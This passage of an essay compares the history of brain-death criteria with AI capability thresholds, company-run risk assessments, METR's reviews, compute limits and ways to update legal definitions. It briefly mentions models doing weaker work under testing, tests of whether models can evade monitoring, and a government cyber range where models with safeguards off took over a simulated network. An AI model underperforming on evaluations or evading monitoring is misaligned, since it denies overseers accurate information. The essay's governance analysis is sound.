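The remedies for brain death therefore carry over only in part. Stricter tests help when evaluators have left something out, for instance by giving a model too few tools. A legislature could also change the law to refer to a score under a named setup, which would remove the mismatch on paper, but a model that did weaker work in the test would then be legally below the threshold as well. Accepting the mismatch is reasonable only if people have some idea how large it is. Doctors can say that roughly a quarter to a half of the patients who pass may still have a working hypothalamus, and that almost none of them will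 recover. An evaluator with a single score of 10 per cent cannot tell whether the model's real ability is 10 per cent, 20 per cent or much more. (What a regulator should do when nobody can rule out a danger is a further question.)

Experience with earlier cases may also be less useful in AI. Brains work in much the same way from one patient to the next, so doctors can still learn something about a patient today from a study done in the 1970s. But a new AI model might react to a test differently from its predecessor. An evaluator who had good reason to trust a method after checking it on the older model could still get the wrong answer for the newer one.

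## Does it matter who writes the criteria?

The people who write criteria for brain death or dangerous AI capabilities may gain from where they draw the line. Two of the thirteen members of the Harvard committee specialised in transplants, and AI companies write the thresholds that determine when they must pay for stronger safeguards. Critics in both fields have treated such interests as evidence that the line is in the wrong place. Historians can check the Harvard committee's letters and drafts for signs that an interest in transplants influenced its criteria.

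### The committee's letters and drafts

In 1954 Joseph Murray performed the first successful kidney transplant, between identical twins, working with the kidney specialist John Merrill. The committee also had three neurologists (Robert Schwab, Raymond Adams and Derek Denny-Brown) and a neurosurgeon, so coma specialists outnumbered transplant specialists two to one.

Henry Beecher wrote to the dean in September 1967 about desperate attempts at resuscitation. He said they sometimes saved only "a decerebrated individual", and that hospitals had more and more such patients. Murray attended the meeting that followed and offered his support. Beecher thanked him and agreed that they should work towards "a new definition of death".

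The members then disagreed about whether they were defining death at all. According to De Georgia, Schwab wrote to Beecher, "Do not attempt to redefine death", and advised him to seek agreement only on what counted as irreversible coma. Schwab himself had declared a patient with a beating heart dead in 1954. Murray wanted to define death, and on his copy of a draft he crossed out "irreversible coma" and wrote in "death". Beecher wavered between the two positions, and in his own paper he called any updating of the moment of death "a legal impossibility at present". The published report kept both ideas, with coma in the title and a new criterion for death in the first sentence.

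An earlier draft was blunter about organs. According to a *New Yorker* article quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *questioning brain death* (2018), the committee had written of a "great need for the tissues and organs of the hopelessly comatose" to restore patients who were "still salvageable". The dean, Robert Ebert, objected that "the connotation of this statement is unfortunate", and the committee replaced the sentence with the milder one about obsolete criteria and controversy in obtaining organs. Readers in 1968 could see that organs were one reason for the new criteria, but not how strongly some members felt about them.

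### Transplants or hopeless treatment

De Georgia argues that transplantation was not a main force behind the new definition. Schwab began working on the idea in the early 1950s as part of research on coma. Beecher wrote to the dean three months before Christiaan Barnard transplanted a heart. Three days after that operation, Beecher gave a lecture on the right to be let alone, in which he urged caution and treated transplantation as an experiment. Gary Belkin, a psychiatrist and historian, and the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks also put more weight on hopeless treatment and the study of coma than on transplantation. The World Medical Association, which issued its own statement on death in Sydney on the day the Harvard report appeared, also said it had been concerned with the subject since well before "the present heart transplant furor".

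For *A change of heart and a change of mind?* (1997), Mita Giacomini studied the committee's files, the proceedings of an international conference on transplant ethics, and decades of medical literature and press coverage. She found that researchers disputed and negotiated many features of brain death throughout the 1960s, and she rejected the idea that ventilators and the EEG simply produced brain-dead patients and determined how doctors should recognise them. She concluded that transplant interests, "perhaps more kidney than heart", were particularly influential in shaping the final criteria.

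The word "kidney" weakens De Georgia's argument from dates. Robert Truog told the Harvard Gazette (2018) that Beecher persuaded the dean early in 1968, which would place the approach after Barnard's operation, but the letter of September 1967 shows that Beecher had raised the matter before the operation. The letter therefore rules out the first heart transplant as the original cause, but not kidney transplants, which Murray had been performing with organs from dead donors since 1962.

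De Georgia and Giacomini are also partly answering different questions. His best evidence is about where the idea came from, while hers is about why the published criteria took the form they did. A committee can adopt a test for reasons different from those of the neurologist who invented it.

The word "death" in the Harvard Medical School report served both transplant surgeons and doctors who wanted to turn off respirators. Surgeons who wanted a heart that was still beating could not turn off the respirator and wait for the patient to die. Other doctors could, on the view Pope Pius XII set out in 1957, when he declared that they need not use extraordinary means to keep hopeless patients alive. His address is the only work in the report's reference list. But American doctors feared a homicide charge for turning off the machine, and the committee recommended declaring death first partly to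 protect them. The report's use of the word therefore does not show which purpose mattered more.

The suspicion had arisen by 1971, when The Harvard Crimson reported that Beecher had told a scientific meeting in Chicago that philosophers and theologians had called his definition "callous", "unsavory" and "dangerous". They feared that doctors would use it to take organs from people who were alive under existing law. Beecher answered that doctors had accepted it as "an ethical definition", but this was unlikely to reassure people who distrusted doctors. Capron later wrote in *Beecher Dépassé* that other medical developments of the time made the committee's solution more important and "somewhat problematic".

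### Keeping surgeons out of the declaration

The committee suggested that the doctors who declare a patient dead and turn off the respirator should take no part in any later transplant, to avoid "any appearance of self-interest". Giacomini found that transplant interests had tried and failed to keep a role for surgeons in the diagnosis. So on this point the published report went against the transplant interests that critics say controlled it.

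The suggestion also became law. The model American statute on organ donation, which uniform-law drafters approved in the same summer of 1968, barred the doctor who determined the time of death from removing or transplanting the organs. The current wording, quoted in the hospital policy *Determination of Death by Brain Death Criteria in Adults* (2014), extends the ban to the doctor attending the patient at death.

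The rule separates the person who applies the criteria from the person who benefits, but it does not restrict who writes the criteria. Under the committee's recommendation, Murray could not have declared his own donor dead, yet he helped decide what every other doctor would look for. The committee also wanted the physician in charge of the patient to make the decision after consulting colleagues directly involved in the case. It thought sharing the responsibility would help protect the doctors if anyone later questioned the declaration. Israel excludes the treating doctors, which makes the decision more independent but leaves it to doctors who know less about the patient.

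A different gap emerged in July 2025, when the US Department of Health and Human Services published the results of an investigation into the organisation that arranges organ donation in Kentucky and parts of neighbouring states. Investigators examined 351 cases in which someone had authorised donation but it had not gone ahead. They found concerning features in 103, including 73 patients with neurological signs that should have ruled out donation. At least 28 patients may not have been dead when the organisation began the process of procuring their organs. The department pointed to poor neurological assessments, weak coordination with medical teams and questionable consent practices.

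These figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of brain death tests, because the investigation centred on patients who were expected to become donors after their hearts stopped, and most had never been diagnosed as brain dead. Investigators also chose cases in which something had already interrupted the donation, so 103 out of 351 is not an estimate for donors in general. But the cases do show a limit of separating roles. The legal rule applies to the doctor who declares death, and in these cases the problems began earlier, while organ procurement staff were preparing patients who had not yet been declared dead.

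### The AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had opposite interests in how AGI was defined, and each could watch the other. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its pre-AGI technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the terms from there. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to later technology, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. The only public definition was the phrase in OpenAI's charter about outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work".

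The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was a sensible bargain for Microsoft, which would give up its rights only once it could expect its money. But it was a very odd description of intelligence, because a company could make $100 billion from a mediocre system with a billion subscribers, or build a brilliant one and give it away. The definition also still required a forecast, since someone would have had to predict whether the systems could generate the profits.

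In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, though the announcement did not name the experts or specify the definition they would apply (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. But the companies had already reduced the stakes of the panel's decision by extending Microsoft's rights to models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI.

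Microsoft and OpenAI changed the terms again on 27 April 2026. Under the new terms (Microsoft, 2026), the revenue payments run through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the licence runs through 2032. Willison and The Verge both read this as the end of the clause. If the panel verified AGI in 2027, the payments and the licence would continue unchanged, whereas under the October terms the revenue share and the research rights would have ended.

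Neither company had to win the argument about AGI, because both could accept a date and a cap instead. That was possible because their dispute was really about dividing money. A legislature worried about a dangerous model can't remove the danger by agreeing on a date, although it can copy the panel. The companies' opposed interests kept either from choosing a definition alone. The definition they agreed on suited them both, but neither had a reason to ask whether it would suit anyone else.

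### When a company judges its own threshold

Anthropic has had to decide whether it crossed a threshold that it set in its own policy, for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), two conditions must hold. The company must observe or expect overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than, say, more computing power.

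Anthropic's first attempts to show that it was below such a threshold did not persuade outsiders. In May 2026, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models, and METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

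In the August report, the company again said that it had not met the threshold, but with less confidence than before. Its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", according to a news report carried by Webull, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models. The company wrote in the public version that AI had not yet sped up progress "by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version, which METR was allowed to read, was just under two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

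The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was also misleading, because a reader would not guess that the company's own estimate was so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the company's early warning threshold.

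METR's separate estimate for October was also inconclusive. METR put progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement, based on a combined index of benchmark scores, as 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

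The baseline matters as much as the measurement. Suppose a company's models now gain 20 points a year on some index, exactly double the average of 10 in the comparison period. If the fastest sustained stretch before AI helped was 11 points a year, the ratio under Anthropic's wording falls to 1.8 and the company is below the threshold. If it was 9, the ratio is 2.2 and the company is above it. An author with an interest in the answer can therefore get it by choosing among defensible baselines, without falsifying anything.

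In early November, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from existing ones. Its policy allows this because the wording is "observe or expect", so either is enough. That wording would also have let the company declare sooner if it had expected the acceleration sooner.

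Anthropic can also change the threshold, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision is not evidence of bad faith in a field that moves this quickly, and doctors also revised the Harvard criteria repeatedly. But no single hospital could rewrite the test shortly before applying it to its own patient, as Anthropic could with its own models.

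By contrast, OpenAI recently rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that its own tests supported the rating. Both models took over a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, so the result is a poor forecast of an attack on a well-guarded company. The case still bears on who judges, because the institute ran its own test and did not have to rely on OpenAI's word.

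### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can check a company only if it gives them access, and companies have recently begun to give them much more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but may require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. These groups also publish independently, within a scope agreed in advance, but OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

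The earlier review had stricter formal terms. Anthropic had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it. The company redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from its internal risk report, so there was less to redact.

The investigation of faster research was far deeper. METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some fifteen interviews, and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason,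 and many people worried about AI would share it, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give the same one.

METR kept the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. This helps readers a great deal, because they at least know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still can't check the reasoning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, but suggests that Congress demand the full version. A committee with the power to subpoena documents could read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

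Even evaluators with this much access depend on the company in smaller ways. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of the models for its analysis. Brinsa notes that the company could decline individual requests, and that METR worked from records and interviews without trying out the unreleased models. An evaluator who wants to be invited back also has some reason to soften its criticism. Bank examiners don't have this problem because the law gives them access to the banks.

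The delay has at least shrunk. Giacomini's study of the Harvard committee's files appeared 29 years after the committee finished, while METR published its comparison of Anthropic's private and public reports within about three months. Whether three months is soon enough depends on how quickly the models improve. The August report described models only up to 15 July, and *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) remarks that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

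### When a motive counts against a line

An author with a stake in the criteria can still be right. The claim that nobody who meets the Harvard signs will recover is true or false regardless of what Murray wanted, and other people could and did investigate it. Besides the federal study of 187 patients, two Minnesota doctors, Mohandas and Chou, developed their own criteria from autopsy findings in 1971 and dropped the EEG altogether. For a claim like this, the transplant surgeons' interest was a good reason to check, but once others had checked, it gave little further reason for doubt.

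It also helps to compare the criteria with what the author would have written to serve the interest alone. A committee that cared only about organs would hardly have required a second examination after 24 hours, because some donors' circulation failed during the wait. It might have included patients in a persistent vegetative state, who would have been a much larger pool of donors. But declaring death *before* turning off the respirator was exactly what a transplant surgeon needed. The criteria look like the work of people who wanted organs but had other concerns too, which is roughly what the letters show.

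When outsiders cannot check an assessment, the assessor's motive matters much more, but it gives reason to doubt only the findings that serve that motive. Suppose 100 models are assessed and 50 are above a danger threshold. A neutral assessor who judges 90 per cent of each group correctly calls 50 models safe and is wrong about 5 of them, or 10 per cent. If the developer does the assessing, it might correctly clear all 50 safe models but also find arguments for clearing 30 of the dangerous ones. It would then be wrong about 30 of the 80 models it calls safe, or 37.5 per cent, but right about all 20 it calls dangerous.

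So a company's reassurances are less believable than its admissions. By that reasoning, OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Anthropic's November statement are more believable than Anthropic's claim in August to be below a factor of two. But this holds only if admissions can only hurt the company, and a business about to sell shares may profit from telling investors that its models are speeding up its own research. Legal penalties for false statements in a securities filing make fabrication unlikely, but they don't stop a company from choosing when to be frank. The British test of OpenAI's models is valuable partly because readers don't have to guess at the company's motives.

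Some parts of a criterion are value judgments, which replication can't check. One example is whether a patient with a destroyed brain and a beating heart is dead. The philosopher Peter Singer called brain death "an ethical choice masquerading as a medical fact". Daniel Wikler, the staff philosopher of the President's Commission, had argued for the higher-brain view. He later told the *New Yorker* that he had considered the Commission's theory of death "demonstrably untrue, but so what?" He had seen no downside at the time.

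Wikler's remark is more damaging than Murray's pencil marks, although Wikler, unlike Murray, had no patients waiting for kidneys. Murray thought that people with destroyed brains should count as dead, and he told his colleagues so. The Commission gave the public a justification that Wikler, one of its own advisers, did not believe, and when that justification later proved weak, supporters of the whole-brain criterion had to find another. This removed a reason to trust the people who had recommended the criterion, though it doesn't prove that the criterion is bad, since people can defend a good rule with a bad argument.

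Anthropic's factor of two is also a choice of this kind. METR could investigate whether the company had reached it, but data on benchmarks or staffing cannot show that a doubling is the right point to start worrying. If the line had been at 1.5, METR's central estimate of 1.9 would have put the company over it, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 would not have mattered.

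## What happens when technology overtakes the wording?

Changes in technology can also make a criterion go wrong long after people have agreed on its wording. This has happened to the word "irreversible" in the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) and is happening to the figure of 10^26 operations in American AI laws.

### Five minutes without a pulse

The UDDA's first ground for declaring death is "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions". Few people had reason to ask what "irreversible" meant until the 1990s, when American surgeons returned to the kind of donor Christiaan Barnard had used in 1967. These patients have no hope of a meaningful recovery and their families have agreed to end life support, but they are not brain-dead. Doctors turn off the ventilator. After the heart stops, they wait, usually for five minutes, in case it restarts by itself. They then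 declare death, and surgeons remove the organs. According to AOPO, the association of American organ procurement organisations, about half of the country's organ donors are now of this kind.

The five-minute wait is meant to rule out a spontaneous recovery, but chest compressions or a bypass machine could often still restore the circulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several things doctors might mean by saying that it "cannot" be restored. The hospital may not have the machine. The patient may have refused resuscitation, which would make using the machine wrong. Or the doctors may know that the machine would move the blood without changing the outcome. None of these makes restoring the circulation physically impossible, which is what "irreversible" ordinarily means.

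The neurologist James Bernat proposed replacing "irreversible" with "permanent". The loss of a function is irreversible if nobody can restart it, and permanent if it will not restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. Permanent loss comes first and becomes irreversible if doctors do nothing, since a brain without blood is soon beyond recovery. Bernat argued that doctors normally declare death when the loss is permanent, before it is irreversible. When a patient who has refused resuscitation dies on an ordinary ward, for example, nobody tries to restart the heart to check whether it is possible.

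Critics reply that a decision not to act cannot make someone dead. Suppose two men have the same illness, and both their hearts stop at noon. One has refused resuscitation, while a team is on its way to the other with a bypass machine. At 12:05 the first man is dead by Bernat's standard and the second is not, though an examination would find no difference between their bodies. If a doctor then ignored the first man's refusal and revived him, a declaration of death at 12:05 would have been false. On this view, Bernat has explained when doctors may reasonably declare death, but not when it happens.

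The critics are right that the two bodies are alike, but their standard is hard to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no agreement on how long doctors would have to wait before the loss was strictly irreversible. Grisez and Boyle suggested an hour in 1979. Symons and Chua would wait until the body was noticeably pale and cool, and Oderberg until it had begun to decay, much as Winslow had demanded in 1740. As long as surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead, waits like these would prevent most donation after the heart stops.

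Parent and Turi (2020), in *Death's Troubled Relationship With the Law*, would write "permanent" into the UDDA. They argue that doctors already follow that standard but do not usually tell families that it differs from the law, which can increase distrust. Unlike Bernat's definition, theirs requires that doctors withhold treatment because it would not restore any "meaningful life qualities". This excludes cases where a doctor simply neglects to treat the patient, but it also makes death depend on a value judgement. Parent and Turi acknowledge that the reasoning can become circular: the patient is dead because treatment won't help, and treatment won't help because the patient is dead. Robert Truog and Franklin Miller called the change "gerrymandering the definition of death". The attempt to revise the UDDA stalled, so "irreversible" remains in the model act.

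Heart transplants made the problem more obvious. In 2008 a team in Denver reported transplanting hearts from three newborns. In two of the cases, it had waited only 75 seconds after the heart stopped. Robert Veatch objected that a heart that beats again in another child cannot have stopped irreversibly. Defenders could answer that the law is about the donor's circulation, which never resumed.

### Restarting the donor's circulation

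In normothermic regional perfusion (NRP), the donor's circulation does resume. Surgeons use a pump to send warm, oxygenated blood through part of the donor's body while keeping it from the brain. The steps below follow a description by The Alliance, an American organ donation group.

1. After the family has agreed to end life support, the patient's breathing and circulation stop, and doctors declare death.
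2. Nobody touches the body for two to five minutes.
3. Surgeons open the chest and abdomen with one long cut.
4. They clamp the arteries that lead to the head. They also vent them, which means opening them so that any blood that gets past the clamps drains away.
5. They put tubes into the aorta, the body's main artery, and the right atrium of the heart, and connect them to the pump.
6. The pump restores blood flow to the chest and abdomen together. (In another version, it supplies only the abdomen.) The organs begin to recover from the minutes without oxygen, and surgeons can see how well they work before removing them.

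When the pump supplies the chest, the donor's own heart usually starts beating again.

Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) can provide more organs in better condition. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant, and about 12 die each day because of the shortage, according to NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026). In Magee's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*, the president of the national transplant network also defends NRP as a way of honouring what donors wanted.

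But normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) undermines the argument from permanence. Doctors could declare death five minutes after circulation stopped because nobody was going to restart it. In NRP, surgeons restart it. Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, told NPR, "It's taking organs from people who are no longer dead."

Defenders can answer that only circulation to the brain matters, and the clamps prevent that from resuming. This moves the argument from the UDDA's first ground to its second, which requires the irreversible loss of all brain functions. Nobody tests for brain death in those few minutes, and a brain may still be able to recover after five minutes without blood. If it can, the clamps prevent its recovery. Smith (2026) makes this accusation in the title of *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death*. A defender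 could reply that the clamps leave the brain without blood, exactly as it would be in an ordinary donation. That is a fair reply about what happens to the donor, but it doesn't show that the donor meets either ground as written.

The clamps can also fail. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, warned its members in *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) that it had verified cases in which blood reached the brain. The causes could be a faulty clamp, unusual anatomy or side channels that surgeons had not noticed. OPTN called such cases extremely rare. Claire Morgan, the transplant surgeon who first reported them to the government, told NPR that there had been "signs of life".

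### The guidelines of November 2026

There was no national policy on NRP until 2026. In March 2025, HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, passed on a concern that local organ procurement organisations were following different protocols, so the conditions under which patients underwent NRP varied widely (HRSA, 2025). HRSA later directed the network to write common rules. The network's board approved the first part of these rules on 6 November 2026, and it takes effect on 6 December.

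Under the new policy, surgeons should clamp the blood vessels and also cut holes in them above the clamps. The policy also recommends against giving donors paralysing drugs, which would hide any movement. Movement could be a warning that the brain was working, although it would not prove it, because spinal reflexes can also cause movement. OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026) reports that members of the group drafting the rules also agreed that staff should always tell families when NRP is planned.

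Morgan told NPR that the policy adds little protection because most surgeons already clamp and vent the vessels. She also objected that the board used an emergency procedure to adopt the first part before the public could comment. Matthew DeCamp, a bioethicist at the University of Colorado, thought the network should have settled the ethical questions first. Raymond Lynch, HRSA's director of transplantation, answered that the second safeguard matters if a clamp fails, and that NRP is safe and ethical when surgeons do it properly.

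Lynch's point about the clamps is sound, and a common rule is better than dozens of local ones. But the network can only regulate how surgeons carry out the procedure. Whether a person whose circulation has resumed is dead depends on the criterion for death, and a surgical guideline cannot change a state's statute.

### Pigs, hours after death

Researchers have also restored activity in tissue that had been without blood for much longer than five minutes. In 2019 Nenad Sestan's team at Yale reported an experiment on the brains of pigs from a slaughterhouse. Starting four hours after the pigs died, the team pumped a blood substitute through the brains for six hours. Cells took up oxygen and sugar again, blood vessels responded to a drug, and neurons in tissue samples could still fire. The team found no coordinated electrical activity across the brain, but the fluid contained a drug that suppressed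 such activity.

In 2022 the same laboratory used a similar system on whole pigs an hour after their hearts had stopped, and restored some cellular activity in the heart, liver, kidneys and other organs.

Neither experiment brought back a conscious animal. Under the President's Commission's distinction between functions and mere cell activity, the brains in the first experiment were still dead. But if a later machine restored a real brain function after four hours, a court that read "irreversible" literally might have to conclude that some people had been alive when doctors declared them dead. What counts as irreversible depends on what technology can reverse, so it can change without anyone amending the statute. Doctors have avoided that result by treating "irreversible" as if it meant "permanent".

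### How a compute threshold ages

Judges and officials cannot reinterpret a number such as 10^26 in the same way.

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, many of them considerably fewer. The next day, backslashN noted in a forum discussion (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) that Anthropic had confirmed that the count included reinforcement learning. California's inclusion of later training in its count would therefore not by itself put these models over the state's threshold.

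The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same discussion, thought the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, had probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53. But the law requires a published report only for new *frontier models*, so Anthropic could release models below that threshold without one.

The gap will probably grow. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Computing power would still matter a great deal, because companies also use it to run experiments and produce training data. A threshold based on a single training run would not count that use.

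Developers need less computation for the same result because they find better training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that such gains amount to about a factor of six each year. After *t* years, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would therefore take

*10^26 ÷ 6^t*

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 operations after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 about 14 months before Anthropic's statement, by which time the figure would have fallen to about 1.2 × 10^25. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. By this estimate, the change would do little more than restore the level of ability the law covered when Newsom signed it, and within another year the new threshold would be about five times too high to cover that level.

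The factor of six is an average, and a small laboratory might not get the full gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique improves efficiency by 10 per cent in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25. But if AI's help with research doubled the pace, one year would bring the reduction that the calculation assigns to two.

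### Which way should the number move?

Lawmakers who want a threshold to keep covering the same dangerous abilities would have to lower it every year. After three years at the same rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 4.6 × 10^23, not far above the roughly 3 × 10^23 that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The law would then cover many small developers, most of them with harmless models, and the threshold would be much less useful for singling out dangerous ones.

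Lawmakers who want to cover only the most advanced models might have to raise the threshold instead, if the largest training runs keep growing. The European Union's category follows the most advanced models, so officials cannot tell from better algorithms alone whether to raise or lower its threshold. Officials first have to decide whether a threshold should track the most advanced models or a fixed level of danger.

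Replacing the operation count with another proxy would not necessarily help. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss has a similar weakness. In Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 (lower is better) and scored 137 on an index of general ability. The later o3 had a higher loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

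Developers could also make a model's loss look worse at little cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding an index of the model's ability after all training, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. A combination would probably stay useful longer than a single number, though benchmarks also go out of date.

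### Four devices for updating a definition

Legislators can plan for change by deferring to a profession, letting officials amend a numerical threshold, requiring regular reviews, or giving the law an expiry date. Each option gives control to different people.

| Device | What can change | Who controls it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference to a profession | The tests, but not the criterion | Professional societies | The old tests continue |
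| EU delegated act | The number of operations, and the benchmarks and indicators used alongside it | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The old number continues |
| California's yearly review | Nothing directly, since the department only recommends | The state legislature and governor | The old number continues |
| Sunset clause | The whole law, or any part that expires | Whoever has the votes to renew it or block renewal | The law or provision lapses |

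A profession can change its tests as soon as its members agree, but that can take a long time. The American Academy of Neurology published its guideline for adults in 2010 and replaced it in 2023. The transplant network, which has official powers that a medical society lacks, had a policy on NRP in force just over a year after its safety notice. It moved that fast partly because it skipped public comment at first. Deferring to the profession also doesn't fix the wording of the statute, which still says "irreversible". For AI, companies would currently do much of the updating.

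The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of an EU law without passing a new one. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If the right threshold falls sixfold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and 2.4 in six, on top of any change during drafting. This is the only one of the four devices that could keep a number in a statute roughly up to date. But the Commission has to choose to use it, and the threshold was still 10^25 in the text in force in July 2026.

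California's review is slower. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review had not changed any of them by early December 2026. The legislature would have to pass a bill to adopt a recommendation. Most Californian laws take effect on the January after they pass, so a number that was right in January 2027 might not apply until January 2028, when it would be six times too high. The legislature could act faster by passing an urgency bill, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

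A sunset clause makes lawmakers revisit a law on a fixed date, but it favors those who want no law. The 1994 assault weapons ban expired in 2004 because Congress had limited it to ten years and did not renew it. An AI law with a two-year sunset could have a threshold 36 times too high by the end of its term, and then expire with no replacement if the two houses disagreed about a new one.

Lawmakers could reverse this by making the exemption expire instead of the duties. A law might cover every general-purpose model but exempt those below a certain number of operations for one year at a time. If the legislature didn't renew the exemption, the law would cover more models instead of fewer. Companies that opposed the wider coverage would have a reason to help agree on a new number, but small developers could face costly duties because a vote was late.

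## Must everyone use the same definition?

Even if one state keeps its definition of death up to date, another state may use a different one. Jahi McMath has two death certificates for this reason. California's puts her death in December 2013, when she was 13, and New Jersey's puts it in June 2018.

### Jahi McMath

On 9 December 2013 McMath had throat surgery for sleep apnoea at Children's Hospital Oakland. That evening she bled heavily and her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Two physicians examined her on separate days, and on 12 December they declared her brain-dead. Her mother, Nailah Winkfield, went to court to keep the ventilator on. She believed her daughter was alive as long as her heart was beating.

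Judge Evelio Grillo appointed Paul Fisher, the head of child neurology at Stanford, as an independent expert. Fisher found that McMath made no attempt to breathe, had a flat EEG and had no blood flow to her brain. On Christmas Eve Grillo ruled that she was legally dead, but he ordered the hospital to keep her on the ventilator for the time being. In January, under an unusual agreement with the family, the hospital released her, still on a ventilator, to the county coroner. The coroner released her to her mother, who took her to New Jersey.

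Several experts expected her body to fail soon, and one of her doctors told a court that it was already deteriorating. In New Jersey, doctors fed her through a tube and replaced missing hormones, and she stabilised. Alan Shewmon, the neurologist who had collected cases of long survival, blamed the earlier decline on four weeks without food and untreated hormone deficiencies. She spent most of the next four years in an apartment with a ventilator and round-the-clock nurses. She grew and had three menstrual periods, so her hypothalamus was probably still working, as it is in many patients who are diagnosed as brain-dead.

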